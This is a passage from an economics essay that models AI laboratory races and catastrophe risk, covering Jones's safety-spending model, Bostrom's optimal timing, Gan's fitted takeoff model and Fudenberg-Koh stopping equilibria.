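In Jones's full baseline, spending can remove up to half of a 1 percent risk that strikes after ten years, and the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of output a year. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent but was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. He chose the ranges himself, so the simulation results reflect his uncertainty and do not measure the danger. The calculations count only people alive now. Jones concludes that the actions of AI laboratories have "huge externalities".

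### The people in charge would die too

A comparison based on market value leaves out the lives of the executives and staff who decide how fast to go, and who would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Including them hardly changes the totals, since 5,000 people at $10 million each come to $50 billion, a twentieth of the company's value. But the risk to their own lives may change their decisions, because it gives them a reason to think about more than the share price.

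These people are also often rich, and the rich have more to lose. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption for the average American. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of a person's own consumption, where c is their consumption relative to the US average. For someone who consumes ten times the average, that is 69 years' consumption.

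If growth is again 10 percent a year and the danger 1 percent a year, a person wants to stop using the AI once their consumption reaches about 1.57 times the present US average.

| Person's consumption, relative to the US average | Years of AI use the person would choose | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 11.5 | 11% |
| Equal | 4.5 | 4% |
| Double or more | 0 | 0% |

By this reasoning, wealthy executives should be more cautious than the public. But the contestants in the running model already have a strong fear of catastrophe, since each would lose 100 and could win only 12, and they still take an 11 percent risk.

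A stronger fear would still help. If each contestant's own loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the equilibrium risk would fall to 1.1 percent.

### What the public gains from speed

Outsiders also gain something from a faster race. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people already use AI to good effect in healthcare, scientific research and education.

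The planner and the contestants acting jointly choose the same risk whenever outsiders' share of the gains from speed equals their share of the loss, however much the public has at stake. If outsiders' loss, K, is 2,700 and their value of speed, G, is 27, they have nine tenths of both the total loss and the total gain. The social optimum is then 30/3,000, or 1 percent, the same as the joint optimum.

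This weakens the dollar comparison. The population multiplies the benefits as well as the losses, so the $34 trillion figure means little until we know what the public gets in return. But this does not justify the race, because the rivals would still take an 11 percent risk, and outsiders would lose 205 and the contestants 23 compared with the optimum.

The dollar figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the public would have to gain for the risk to be worth taking. A 1 percent risk costs an average American $100,000. Over 40 years, that is $2,500 a year, or about 4.5 percent of the $56,000 that Jones gives for annual consumption. People who could have AI only by accepting this risk would be better off doing so if AI raised their consumption by more than 4.5 percent for the rest of their lives.

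But a race mostly changes when AI arrives. If AI will eventually raise consumption by half, and racing brings this about one year sooner, the average American gains one year of extra consumption, worth $28,000. That would justify an added risk of only about 0.28 percent. This estimate leaves out medical advances, which could make a year's delay much more harmful.

Even a very large gain in consumption doesn't help much if wellbeing has an upper limit. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare scenarios that range from abundance to extinction. They find that a planner who cannot eliminate the risk of extinction may prefer not to develop transformative AI (AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people) at all. That result can reverse if wellbeing has no upper limit, because the gains from abundance can then outweigh the risk of extinction. Even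 then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

The gains are also uneven, while everyone shares the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In Jones's model, people with low consumption are the most willing to gamble on growth, which makes sense only if the growth reaches them.

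### People who are not yet born

Someone due to be born in 2200 would gain little from AI arriving in 2030 instead of 2031, but would never exist if AI caused extinction in 2030. Future generations therefore add a great deal to K and may add very little to G, so the outsiders' gains no longer keep pace with their losses.

How much they add depends on two rates. A planner may discount the future, giving less weight to each later year. And some other catastrophe may end the future anyway, which is the background risk. If both rates are constant, a benefit that continues every year is worth

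1/(discount rate + background risk)

years of that benefit. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a planner who doesn't discount counts 1,000 years' worth. One who discounts at 2 percent a year counts about 48. At that rate, a life a hundred years from now has about a seventh of the weight of one today.

In the running model, suppose the baseline loss of 1,000 represents 40 remaining years for everyone now alive, worth 25 a year. If later generations would have continued that value of 25 a year, the planner's answer changes as follows.

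| Whose losses the planner counts | Total loss | Risk the planner would choose |
|---|---|---|
| The contestants' only | 300 | 1% |
| Everyone alive now, 40 years each | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| All generations, discounted at 2% | 1,190 | 0.25% |
| All generations, discounted at 1% | 2,270 | 0.13% |
| All generations, no discounting | 25,000 | 0.012% |

Counting future people makes little difference to the risk a planner accepts when discounting at 2 percent, but lowers it by a factor of about 25 when the planner does not discount.

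The background risk matters as much as the discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural causes wiping out humanity in any year is less than 1 in 870,000. If nothing else threatened humanity, its undiscounted future would be worth more than 870,000 years.

Future people may also gain from speed if a faster start makes every later year richer. But if wellbeing has an upper limit, the gain from being one year further along in economic growth shrinks as people get richer, while the loss from never existing does not.

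Jones tests the effect of discounting in his second model, in which a planner either uses an AI with a one-off risk of extinction or never uses it. If the AI makes consumption infinite at once and the coefficient of risk aversion is 2, the planner would accept a risk of up to 7.1 percent. With much less discounting, this falls to 3.1 percent. With no discounting it falls to zero, because an endless future is at stake and even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount to the value of each year.

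The result reverses if the AI also halves the death rate. Less discounting then raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too and a patient planner gives that benefit more weight. Jones gives a simple example of a world with a million births a year. Doubling the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years doubles the population from 100 million to 200 million. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing over a long future would accept nearly a 50 percent chance of extinction for that doubling.

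This result depends heavily on two assumptions. First, the planner values a larger population for its own sake. A planner who cared only about average wellbeing at any moment would see little gain in having twice as many equally happy people. Second, the planner cannot wait. Jones points out that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk, and a planner with a very long view loses little by waiting.

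The effect on spending is smaller. In Jones's model, adding one future generation the size of the present population triples the value at stake and raises the best share of output to spend on safety from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. Tripling the total loss would cut the planner's risk to a third in the running model, but in Jones's model the remaining risk falls only from 0.67 to 0.56 percent, because no amount of spending can bring it below 0.5 percent.

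### Counting only people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for both long delays and short ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sums up his 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays in technology can be best, in theory, if they lower existential risk. This holds from what he calls an impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live. If the future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years.

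The 2026 paper takes a person-affecting perspective instead, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

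(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. Discounting lowers it as well. With a 3 percent discount rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit falls to 44 percent.

The 97 percent is a break-even point against never having the technology. When it is possible to wait, Bostrom's assumptions lead to a much lower figure. Let w be the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes before the launch (1/40), u the chance afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk p of a catastrophic launch. Waiting another year has three effects on the average person:

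- It lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch by about rp.
- The person may die before the launch. This has probability w and costs the 1 − p chance of a long life.
- The person lives an extra ordinary year, which is worth u as a fraction of the long life.

Waiting pays as long as rp + u is greater than w(1 − p). The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to

p = (w − u)/(r + w)

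For a planner who counts all generations without discounting, a year's delay loses one year out of an expected 1,000, or 0.1 percent of the future. Replacing w with 0.001 and dropping u gives that planner's answer. The table assumes the risk starts at 20 percent.

| Reduction in risk each year | People alive now: launch when risk is | Wait | All generations: launch when risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
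| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 0.4% | 17 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 0.14% | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 0.04% | 2.7 years |

A planner who counts only existing people accepts more risk because about one in 40 of them dies during each year of delay and misses the benefits, whereas future generations can still receive them. A planner who counts all generations but discounts at 2 percent a year behaves almost the same way, because a 2 percent discount rate has nearly the same effect as a 2.5 percent death rate. If the risk falls by 20 percent a year, that planner would launch at a risk of about 9 percent.

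In the first two columns, the wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace, as Bostrom also finds in his own calculations. A short wait is enough when progress is fast, and waiting adds little safety when progress is slow. He also finds that people should wait longer if each extra year of life matters less to them the more years they already have. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

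People alive now don't all want the same launch date, either. Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people should prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If a planner gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date moves earlier. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 probably has less time left than average, disagrees. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom allows for such disagreement, since people may hold different beliefs about the technology's danger or care about their grandchildren.

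A planner with Bostrom's priorities would accept a much higher risk than the running model's baseline of 0.3 percent, because saving lives sooner would make G large. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that risks of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger ones. A laboratory's leaders could therefore want to live and still choose more risk than a planner who counts future generations.

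Racing may still be too risky even for people alive now. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have an AI that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. But that is also when a contestant would most fear that a rival will launch first. In a foreword to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to weigh factors he left out, including the impersonal perspective.

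### When the damage cannot be undone

Waiting can also be valuable because people learn in the meantime. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study the adoption of transformative technologies with large costs and benefits. According to Jones, they show that delaying adoption can be best if the costs are irreversible.

Suppose a technology is worth 10 if it is safe, but has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000. Adopting it now has an expected value of 4.95, so a planner who had to decide immediately would adopt it. Now suppose the planner could wait a year and learn for certain whether the technology is safe, but the delay would reduce the value of a safe technology to 9. Waiting then has an expected value of 8.96, so the planner should wait.

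If people could stop the damage after losing only 100, adopting now would be worth 9.45 and waiting would be a mistake. The calculation is the same for a contestant who would get the whole gain but bear only a tenth of a permanent loss of 1,000, so that contestant would adopt at once even without a rival.

### When going slowly is also dangerous

So far, a larger loss to future generations has always made the planner want to go slower, because the risk is assumed to fall to zero as speed does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a slower world may be more dangerous in the long run, because it spends longer with dangerous technologies that already exist.

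Suppose the world must pass through a stage in which engineered viruses are easy to make and vaccines are slow to develop, with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. If this stage lasts 20 years, the total risk is 18 percent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 10 years and the risk is 9.5 percent. Stopping progress during the stage would make extinction eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will sacrifice more consumption for safety, so the danger may rise and then fall as people get richer.

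This argument concerns the risk from having a technology, but the risk from developing it can work differently. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk however quickly people do it, going faster only brings the same total risk forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress usually raises the total risk only if policy fails badly or if the speed itself adds directly to the danger. In the abstract of a newer version (2025), they write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

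The running model can include this danger if the risk becomes

R = hX + D/X

where D sets how dangerous it is to go slowly. With D at 0.1, the risk is lowest, at 2 percent, when total speed X is 10.

| | Speed if D = 0 | Risk | Speed if D = 0.1 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, total loss 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | 11.6 | 2.0% |
| Planner, total loss 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.03% | 10.2 | 2.0% |
| Rivals | 110 | 11% | 111 | 11.2% |

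A tenfold larger loss makes the planner go ten times slower without the new term, but only slightly slower with it, because going below a speed of 10 would make extinction more likely. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations would therefore not want to stop. The rivals still go about ten times too fast because speed adds to the danger in a race, which is one of the exceptions Trammell and Aschenbrenner make.

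If D is much larger, the argument is a stronger defense of the race, because most of the danger would exist without one. With D at 10, even the safest speed carries a 20 percent risk. The planner would accept about that much, and the rivals would take 22.8 percent.

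## How large is the gap in a model fitted to frontier AI?

The running model uses invented numbers, so we can use it to explain why rivals take too much risk but not to estimate how far AI developers are from the best choice. Gan takes his main numbers from a published scenario about AI. In his baseline, three racing laboratories get through a critical stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If one rule set the same pace for all three to maximize only the laboratories' total payoff, the stretch would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent.

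This is a new working paper by one author, and nobody seems to have published a reply or tried to reproduce it. Gan says he used Anthropic's AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and that he checked the output himself. The main formulas are simple enough to check by hand, but the level of danger at each stage comes from the code.

### From computing power to danger

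Gan's takeoff period begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that automates the engineering work of building AI, and ends with an AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Gan measures progress through this period with a capability index F, which runs from 0 to 1.

Each laboratory has a stock of computing power, or compute, that doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does. The laboratory splits this compute among research that makes its AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and serving customers. The baseline shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. In the race, the safety share stays at 5 percent. Each laboratory chooses a single capability research share x for the whole takeoff period and uses the rest to serve customers.

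Capability then grows at the rate

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is total compute and φ(F) measures how much an AI of capability F helps with research. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period. The square root means that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. Since both compute and the AI's usefulness keep growing, progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. At full speed the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

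A laboratory with research share x finishes after

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)) months

With x at 50 percent, this gives 18 months. Halving the share delays the finish by only about 4 months, because a slower laboratory reaches the later stages when it has more compute.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S that makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

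Here h is the state hazard, which comes from having a model in use, and k sets the step hazard, which comes from each gain in capability. At a 5 percent safety share, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64 percent. Both kinds of hazard rise steeply with capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper built on the same takeoff period, puts the full-speed hazard at about 0.005 a month at the start and 1.2 a month at the end. A month at that final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

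### What one more month of delay is worth

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard H. At 50 percent research, the extra safety knowledge removes about 0.108 from H, and the extra exposure to models already in use adds about 0.026 to it. Gan's unrounded figures give a V of 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. One month's delay therefore lowers H from 1.39 to about 1.30 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

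V falls as laboratories slow down, because the delay so far has already removed most of the hazard. A laboratory keeps slowing as long as V is above some minimum, which Gan calls its hurdle. To find the hurdle we need the laboratory's payoff, which is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens. The second discounts the payoff, which arrives at date T, at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. B is the business the laboratory keeps no matter who wins, Π is the prize, and p is the laboratory's chance of winning it. Each of the N laboratories contributes 1/N of H.

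In the baseline, the prize is 3B, so each of three equal laboratories expects a stake of 2B if there is no catastrophe. Suppose one laboratory finishes a month earlier than planned and the others keep to their plans.

- It gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent.
- Its chance of winning rises by 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3B, that is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of its stake.
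- The industry's hazard rises by only V/3, since just a third of the hazard comes from this laboratory.

The laboratory has no reason to change its speed when V/3 equals 2.75 percent, so V is 8.25 percent a month.

The same steps work for any number of laboratories. Let κ be the sensitivity of the contest, so that each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. A month's lead over equal rivals then adds κ(N − 1)/N² to its chance of winning. Multiplying by Π and dividing by the stake, B + Π/N, gives κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). The balance is V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which gives

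V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If speed did not affect the chance of winning, κ would be zero and the hurdle would be Nr. Under a common rule, the hurdle is r, because the laboratories all arrive together, which leaves each one's chance of winning unchanged, and because the hurdle reflects the whole hazard instead of one Nth of it.

In the baseline, κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 2.5. The table also includes a case that Gan uses to separate the two causes. In this case, laboratories still compete for the prize, but each takes into account all the hazard from its own research.

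| | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The common rule is close to a pause of several years followed by a fast finish. With a research share of 0.06 percent, the laboratory has less research compute for the first 58 months than a racing laboratory has on its first day. But compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so progress eventually speeds up, and the second half of the capability index takes less than 5 months. By then safety knowledge has cut the hazard about 380-fold, compared with about 5-fold at the end of the race.

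### How much of the gap comes from the contest

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Gan divides this reduction between the contest and the hazard externality, but the size of each share depends on which he removes first.

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

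The order in which Gan removes the two causes matters because they multiply each other, as they do in the running model. The externality triples the hurdle, from 0.25 to 0.75 percent without the contest and from 2.75 to 8.25 percent with it. The contest multiplies the hurdle by 11, with or without the externality. Whichever cause Gan removes first is counted as causing the part they produce together. Comparing the multipliers, 11 for the contest and 3 for the externality, avoids this problem because they are the same in either order.

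Racing is about 23 times as dangerous as the common rule in cumulative hazard and about 13 times as dangerous in probability. Hazard is the better measure at such high risks. Measured in hazard, the contest accounts for about 95 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 26 percent if it is removed second. The average is 60 percent, slightly lower than when measured in probability.

Gan also reports that the contest accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the racing hurdle and the common rule's. As he points out, this is not independent evidence for the contest, because he fixes the research share at 50 percent, where V is 8.25 percent, and then chooses κ so that the contest accounts for whatever discounting and the externality cannot.

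### If the danger is lower

The 75 percent probability is the highest that Gan considers. When he refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, racing is still more dangerous than the common rule, but by much less.

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month when racing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
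| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Gap in the chance of catastrophe | 69 points | 21 points |
| Contest's share if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |
| Laboratories' payoff under a common rule ÷ payoff when racing | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The last row, which follows from the payoff formula, is a price of anarchy that counts only the racers' payoffs. At the lower level of danger, racing reduces their combined payoff by about a sixth, compared with 70 percent in the baseline.

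The contest matters less because Gan still requires laboratories to choose 50 percent research. Since they have less to fear from speed, a weaker incentive to race is enough to make them choose it. The fitted κ falls from 0.075 to about 0.01, so a year's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning by only about 12 percent. The contest multiplies the hurdle by 2.3, while the hazard externality multiplies it by 3.

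Competition for leadership explains most of the gap only when the danger is high. At a danger level of 25 percent, most of the gap comes on average from each laboratory ignoring the harm its speed does to the others.

### More laboratories and larger prizes

For the other cases Gan holds κ at its baseline value and changes the number of laboratories or the size of the prize.

| | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
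|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 laboratories (baseline) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 laboratories | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3 laboratories, prize equal to B | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| 3 laboratories, prize of 9B | 12.0% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The last rows look alike because safety always gets at least 5 percent, so research cannot go above 95 percent. Without that limit, the fourth and fifth laboratories would add more danger.

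The research share is very sensitive to the hurdle. A hurdle of 5 percent leads to a research share of 11 percent, a hurdle of 8.3 percent leads to 50 percent, and a hurdle of 10.6 percent leads to the maximum. The takeoff period varies much less, because compute growth makes up for much of the difference in shares. The common rule's hurdle does not depend on the prize or κ, so changing them does not affect the risk under that rule.

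A less decisive contest has the same effect as a smaller prize, as in the running model, because the hurdle depends only on the product of κ and π. Gan therefore has to assume a value for π before he can fit κ.

In the rows for more laboratories, the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same, so each laboratory takes a smaller part of it into account. Gan also tries the case where every laboratory adds its own hazard. His formula then gives hurdles of 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent for two, three, four and five laboratories. Laboratories race hardest when there are three, though total risk still rises with each one added. Unlike in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each new laboratory brings its own compute.

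### Where the fit fails

Sometimes no value of κ will make racing laboratories choose 50 percent research.

One such case is when the danger is low. At 50 percent research, a month of delay removes about 6 percent of the cumulative hazard, whatever its size. If the full-speed risk is 10 percent, H is about 0.105 and V is 0.63 percent a month. This is below the hurdle without any contest, 0.75 percent, so laboratories would go faster than 50 percent even if speed won them nothing. The contest's share of the gap shrinks to zero as the full-speed risk falls to about 11.8 percent.

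That limit lies inside the range of expert opinion. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, and a Samotsvety Forecasting estimate of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. He argues that the figure for his model should be higher because the model assumes that a takeoff happens and goes at full speed. This is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how much higher the figure should be.

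The fit also fails if the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months. Spreading the same 75 percent risk over fewer months makes each month more dangerous, so finishing quickly avoids more exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, the exposure part of V is 6.4 percent a month, against 2.6 in the baseline, while the value of extra knowledge hardly changes. V then peaks at 16 percent research and falls beyond that. At 50 percent research, a laboratory that satisfied the hurdle equation would be making its worst choice, and would do better to almost stop or to race as fast as it could. The median forecasts that Gan cites for this stretch of development run from 9 to 18 months, so the fit fails for part of that range.

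The gap remains despite this failure. If κ keeps its baseline value instead, laboratories facing 9- and 12-month takeoffs race at the maximum, with a 77 to 79 percent risk, compared with 8 to 10 percent under a common rule. With a 36-month takeoff, they choose 33 percent research and a 66 percent risk, compared with 4 percent under a common rule. The gap between racing and coordinating is more robust than the laboratories' choice of 50 percent research.

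### Where the 75 percent comes from

The main targets come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The proposals give an 18-month takeoff, three companies and a 75 percent risk at full speed. The risk falls to around 40 percent if independent assessors judge each company's danger and the government caps that danger. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to make safe.

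Gan uses the 40 percent to work out how much a month of safety research achieves. He assumes that the regulated path amounts to a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stays fixed and safety research continues. In his paper on risk ceilings, a year of research cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493 and waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability.

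The AI Futures Project, though, expects companies under such a regime to use safer designs and closer monitoring in addition to delaying. If those account for part of the improvement, a month of research reduces the risk less than Gan assumes. The fit to 50 percent research fails if the pause alone would leave the risk above about 49 percent, not far from the 40 percent he uses.

The 6 percent risk under the common rule depends on extending this judgement much further. Safety knowledge would have to keep building at the same monthly rate for 69 months and protect against much stronger models as well as it does against early ones. If it goes out of date as AI changes, long delays achieve less. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

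Few laboratories could delay for 69 months if someone outside the agreement kept going. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47 percent, which closes 28 of the 69 percentage points in the gap.

### Is 50 percent a realistic race?

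Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, but Anthropic had to describe its costs when it filed to go public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took an estimated 66 percent or more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, which would be around 4 percent of the total.

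The filing is a weak test because it covers one company before takeoff, but it suggests that research shares can be higher than 50 percent. Gan's results would not change if the 18-month pace and the 75 percent risk went with some other share and laboratories raced at that share. The results depend on the assumption that racing laboratories go at the scenario's full speed. When Gan fits the race to 25 or 75 percent research without changing the scenario, the racing risk is 66 or 79 percent, respectively.

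It is harder to tell whether laboratories go fast because of the contest. Tom's Hardware also quotes Anthropic's statement that customer demand exceeds its available compute, so the company is spending most of its compute on research when it could sell more. A company afraid of losing a race might do this, but so might one that expects better models to earn more whatever its rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve its own successors, and refusing to slow down alone. If that reading is right, the filing is better evidence of a contest, but a company seeking investors has reasons to stress the need to keep up, and neither source gives a value for κ.

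### What the benchmark leaves out

Racing laboratories in the model cannot change their safety effort. If they could, they would move all the compute that serves customers into safety, because the payoff formula gives no value to serving customers. Real laboratories need revenue from customers, which would make them slower to cut services in favour of either kind of research. A model that included this revenue would therefore need a stronger contest to produce the same speed.

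Extra safety work could close part of the gap without any delay. In Gan's paper on safety compute, a regulator moves compute from customers to safety while capability advances on schedule. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less dangerous case. But when every racing laboratory has to do more safety research, the laboratories respond by going faster.

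Customers also lose from the 69-month path because better models arrive more than four years later. The paper on safety compute values the services customers receive by the square root of compute times quality. By that formula, if neither path ended in catastrophe, customers would get about 40 percent as much over the first five years on the slow path as on the full-speed path. But the full-speed path has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. After allowing for the risk on both paths, customers can expect about 37 percent of the catastrophe-free, full-speed amount on the slow path and 25 percent on the full-speed path. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, the two paths would be about equal over five years.

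The gap between racing and the common rule is therefore an estimate of how far the laboratories fall short of their own joint interest. Gan's model has no terms for the lives a catastrophe would end or the lives faster AI might save, so it cannot give the social optimum.

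## Does the gap remain when rivals can watch and answer each other?

In Gan's model each laboratory picks one research share at the start and keeps it, and in the running model each contestant picks one speed. Real laboratories can watch what a rival releases and change course. If each could see the other slow down and respond, restraint might be less of a disadvantage. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine this for two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and letting the firms watch each other limits the race but leaves a large gap. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume, and the gap may close completely or stay as wide as before.

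### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms advance their technology at the same pace until they stop, and each sees at once when the other stops. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard grows as the leading technology advances, and a catastrophe ends both firms' profits. Only development is dangerous in this model, so once both firms have stopped, they keep whatever profits they have.

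A firm gains by continuing as long as the rate at which further progress would raise its profits exceeds the hazard.

In this example, whose numbers are invented, two firms share a market of fixed size. Each year of lead multiplies the ratio of a firm's market share to its rival's by about 1.22 (e^0.2), so a one-year lead gives it 55 percent of the market. A firm's profits then grow at an annual rate of 0.2 times its rival's market share, since that is the business it can still win. After t years of development the hazard is 0.01t a year.

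Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the leading firm stops somewhere between two dates:

- The earlier date is when a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In the example this is year 5.2. By then the firm has 74 percent of the market, so its profits grow at 5.2 percent a year (0.2 × 26 percent), and the hazard is also 5.2 percent. The total risk up to that point is 13 percent.
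- The later date is when a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed that the rival was about to stop. Its profits then grow at 10 percent a year, which equals the hazard at year 10. The total risk is 39 percent.

The firms would collectively do best to stop immediately, because the size of the market is fixed and their progress only adds danger.

The later limit comes from reasoning backwards. Suppose one firm stops at year 10. If the other went on, its profits would grow by less than 10 percent a year, because it would be pulling ahead and have less left to win, while the hazard would be above 10 percent. So it stops too. Suppose instead that both firms are still going at year 10. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop as well, leaving each with half the market and no further danger. Going on would be worse, even if the rival stopped. So neither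 firm goes past year 10, and the argument extends to more than two firms.

When only the fastest contestant creates risk and everyone chooses once, as in the variant of the running model described earlier, contestants can get stuck at any speed up to one that makes disaster nearly certain. The worst of these outcomes disappear when contestants can see each other stop.

But the firms still do not stop early when they can watch each other. If both agreed to stop at the start, each could expect half the market. A firm that broke the agreement and went on alone to year 5.2 could expect about 65 percent, even after allowing for the risk. The other firm would see this but could not respond, because it could not restart.

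Stopping first is also unattractive. The table shows the outcome when one firm stops and the other goes on for as long as continuing is profitable, assuming that the firms hardly discount the future. It includes the chance that a catastrophe leaves them with nothing.

| First firm stops | Second firm stops | Chance of catastrophe | First firm's expected share | Second firm's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
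| Year 0 | Year 5.2 | 13% | 23% | 65% |
| Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Year 8 | Year 9 | 33% | 30.0% | 37% |
| Year 10 | Year 10 | 39% | 30.3% | 30.3% |

A firm does better the later it stops, up to year 10, so both firms stop at year 10 in every equilibrium of this example. Year 5.2 is only a limit that they never reach. Even when they can watch each other, they face a 39 percent risk, whereas they would choose zero if they decided together.

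A more dangerous technology makes these firms stop sooner. If the hazard rose twice as fast, they would stop at year 5, with a total risk of 22 percent.

### Best and worst equilibria

In the example, the best and worst equilibria are the same, but they differ when the contest is more decisive. If each year's lead multiplies a firm's odds by about 1.49 (e^0.4), the later limit moves from year 10 to year 20, where the risk is 86 percent. At that risk, a firm would rather drop out early and accept a small share of the market.

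If the firms hardly discount the future, it is best to drop out at about year 7.3. The other firm then continues to year 10 and takes three quarters of the market. Fudenberg and Koh show that there is always an equilibrium in which one particular firm is expected to stop first. Here that equilibrium carries a 39 percent risk of catastrophe, and no equilibrium has a lower risk. Allowing for that risk, the firm that stops first can expect 15 percent of the market and its rival 45 percent.

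Both firms would rather be the second to stop. If nothing settles who stops first, there is another equilibrium in which each holds out for an unpredictable time, hoping the other will stop. The risk then averages 70 percent, the highest of any equilibrium, and each firm's expected payoff is only 15 percent.

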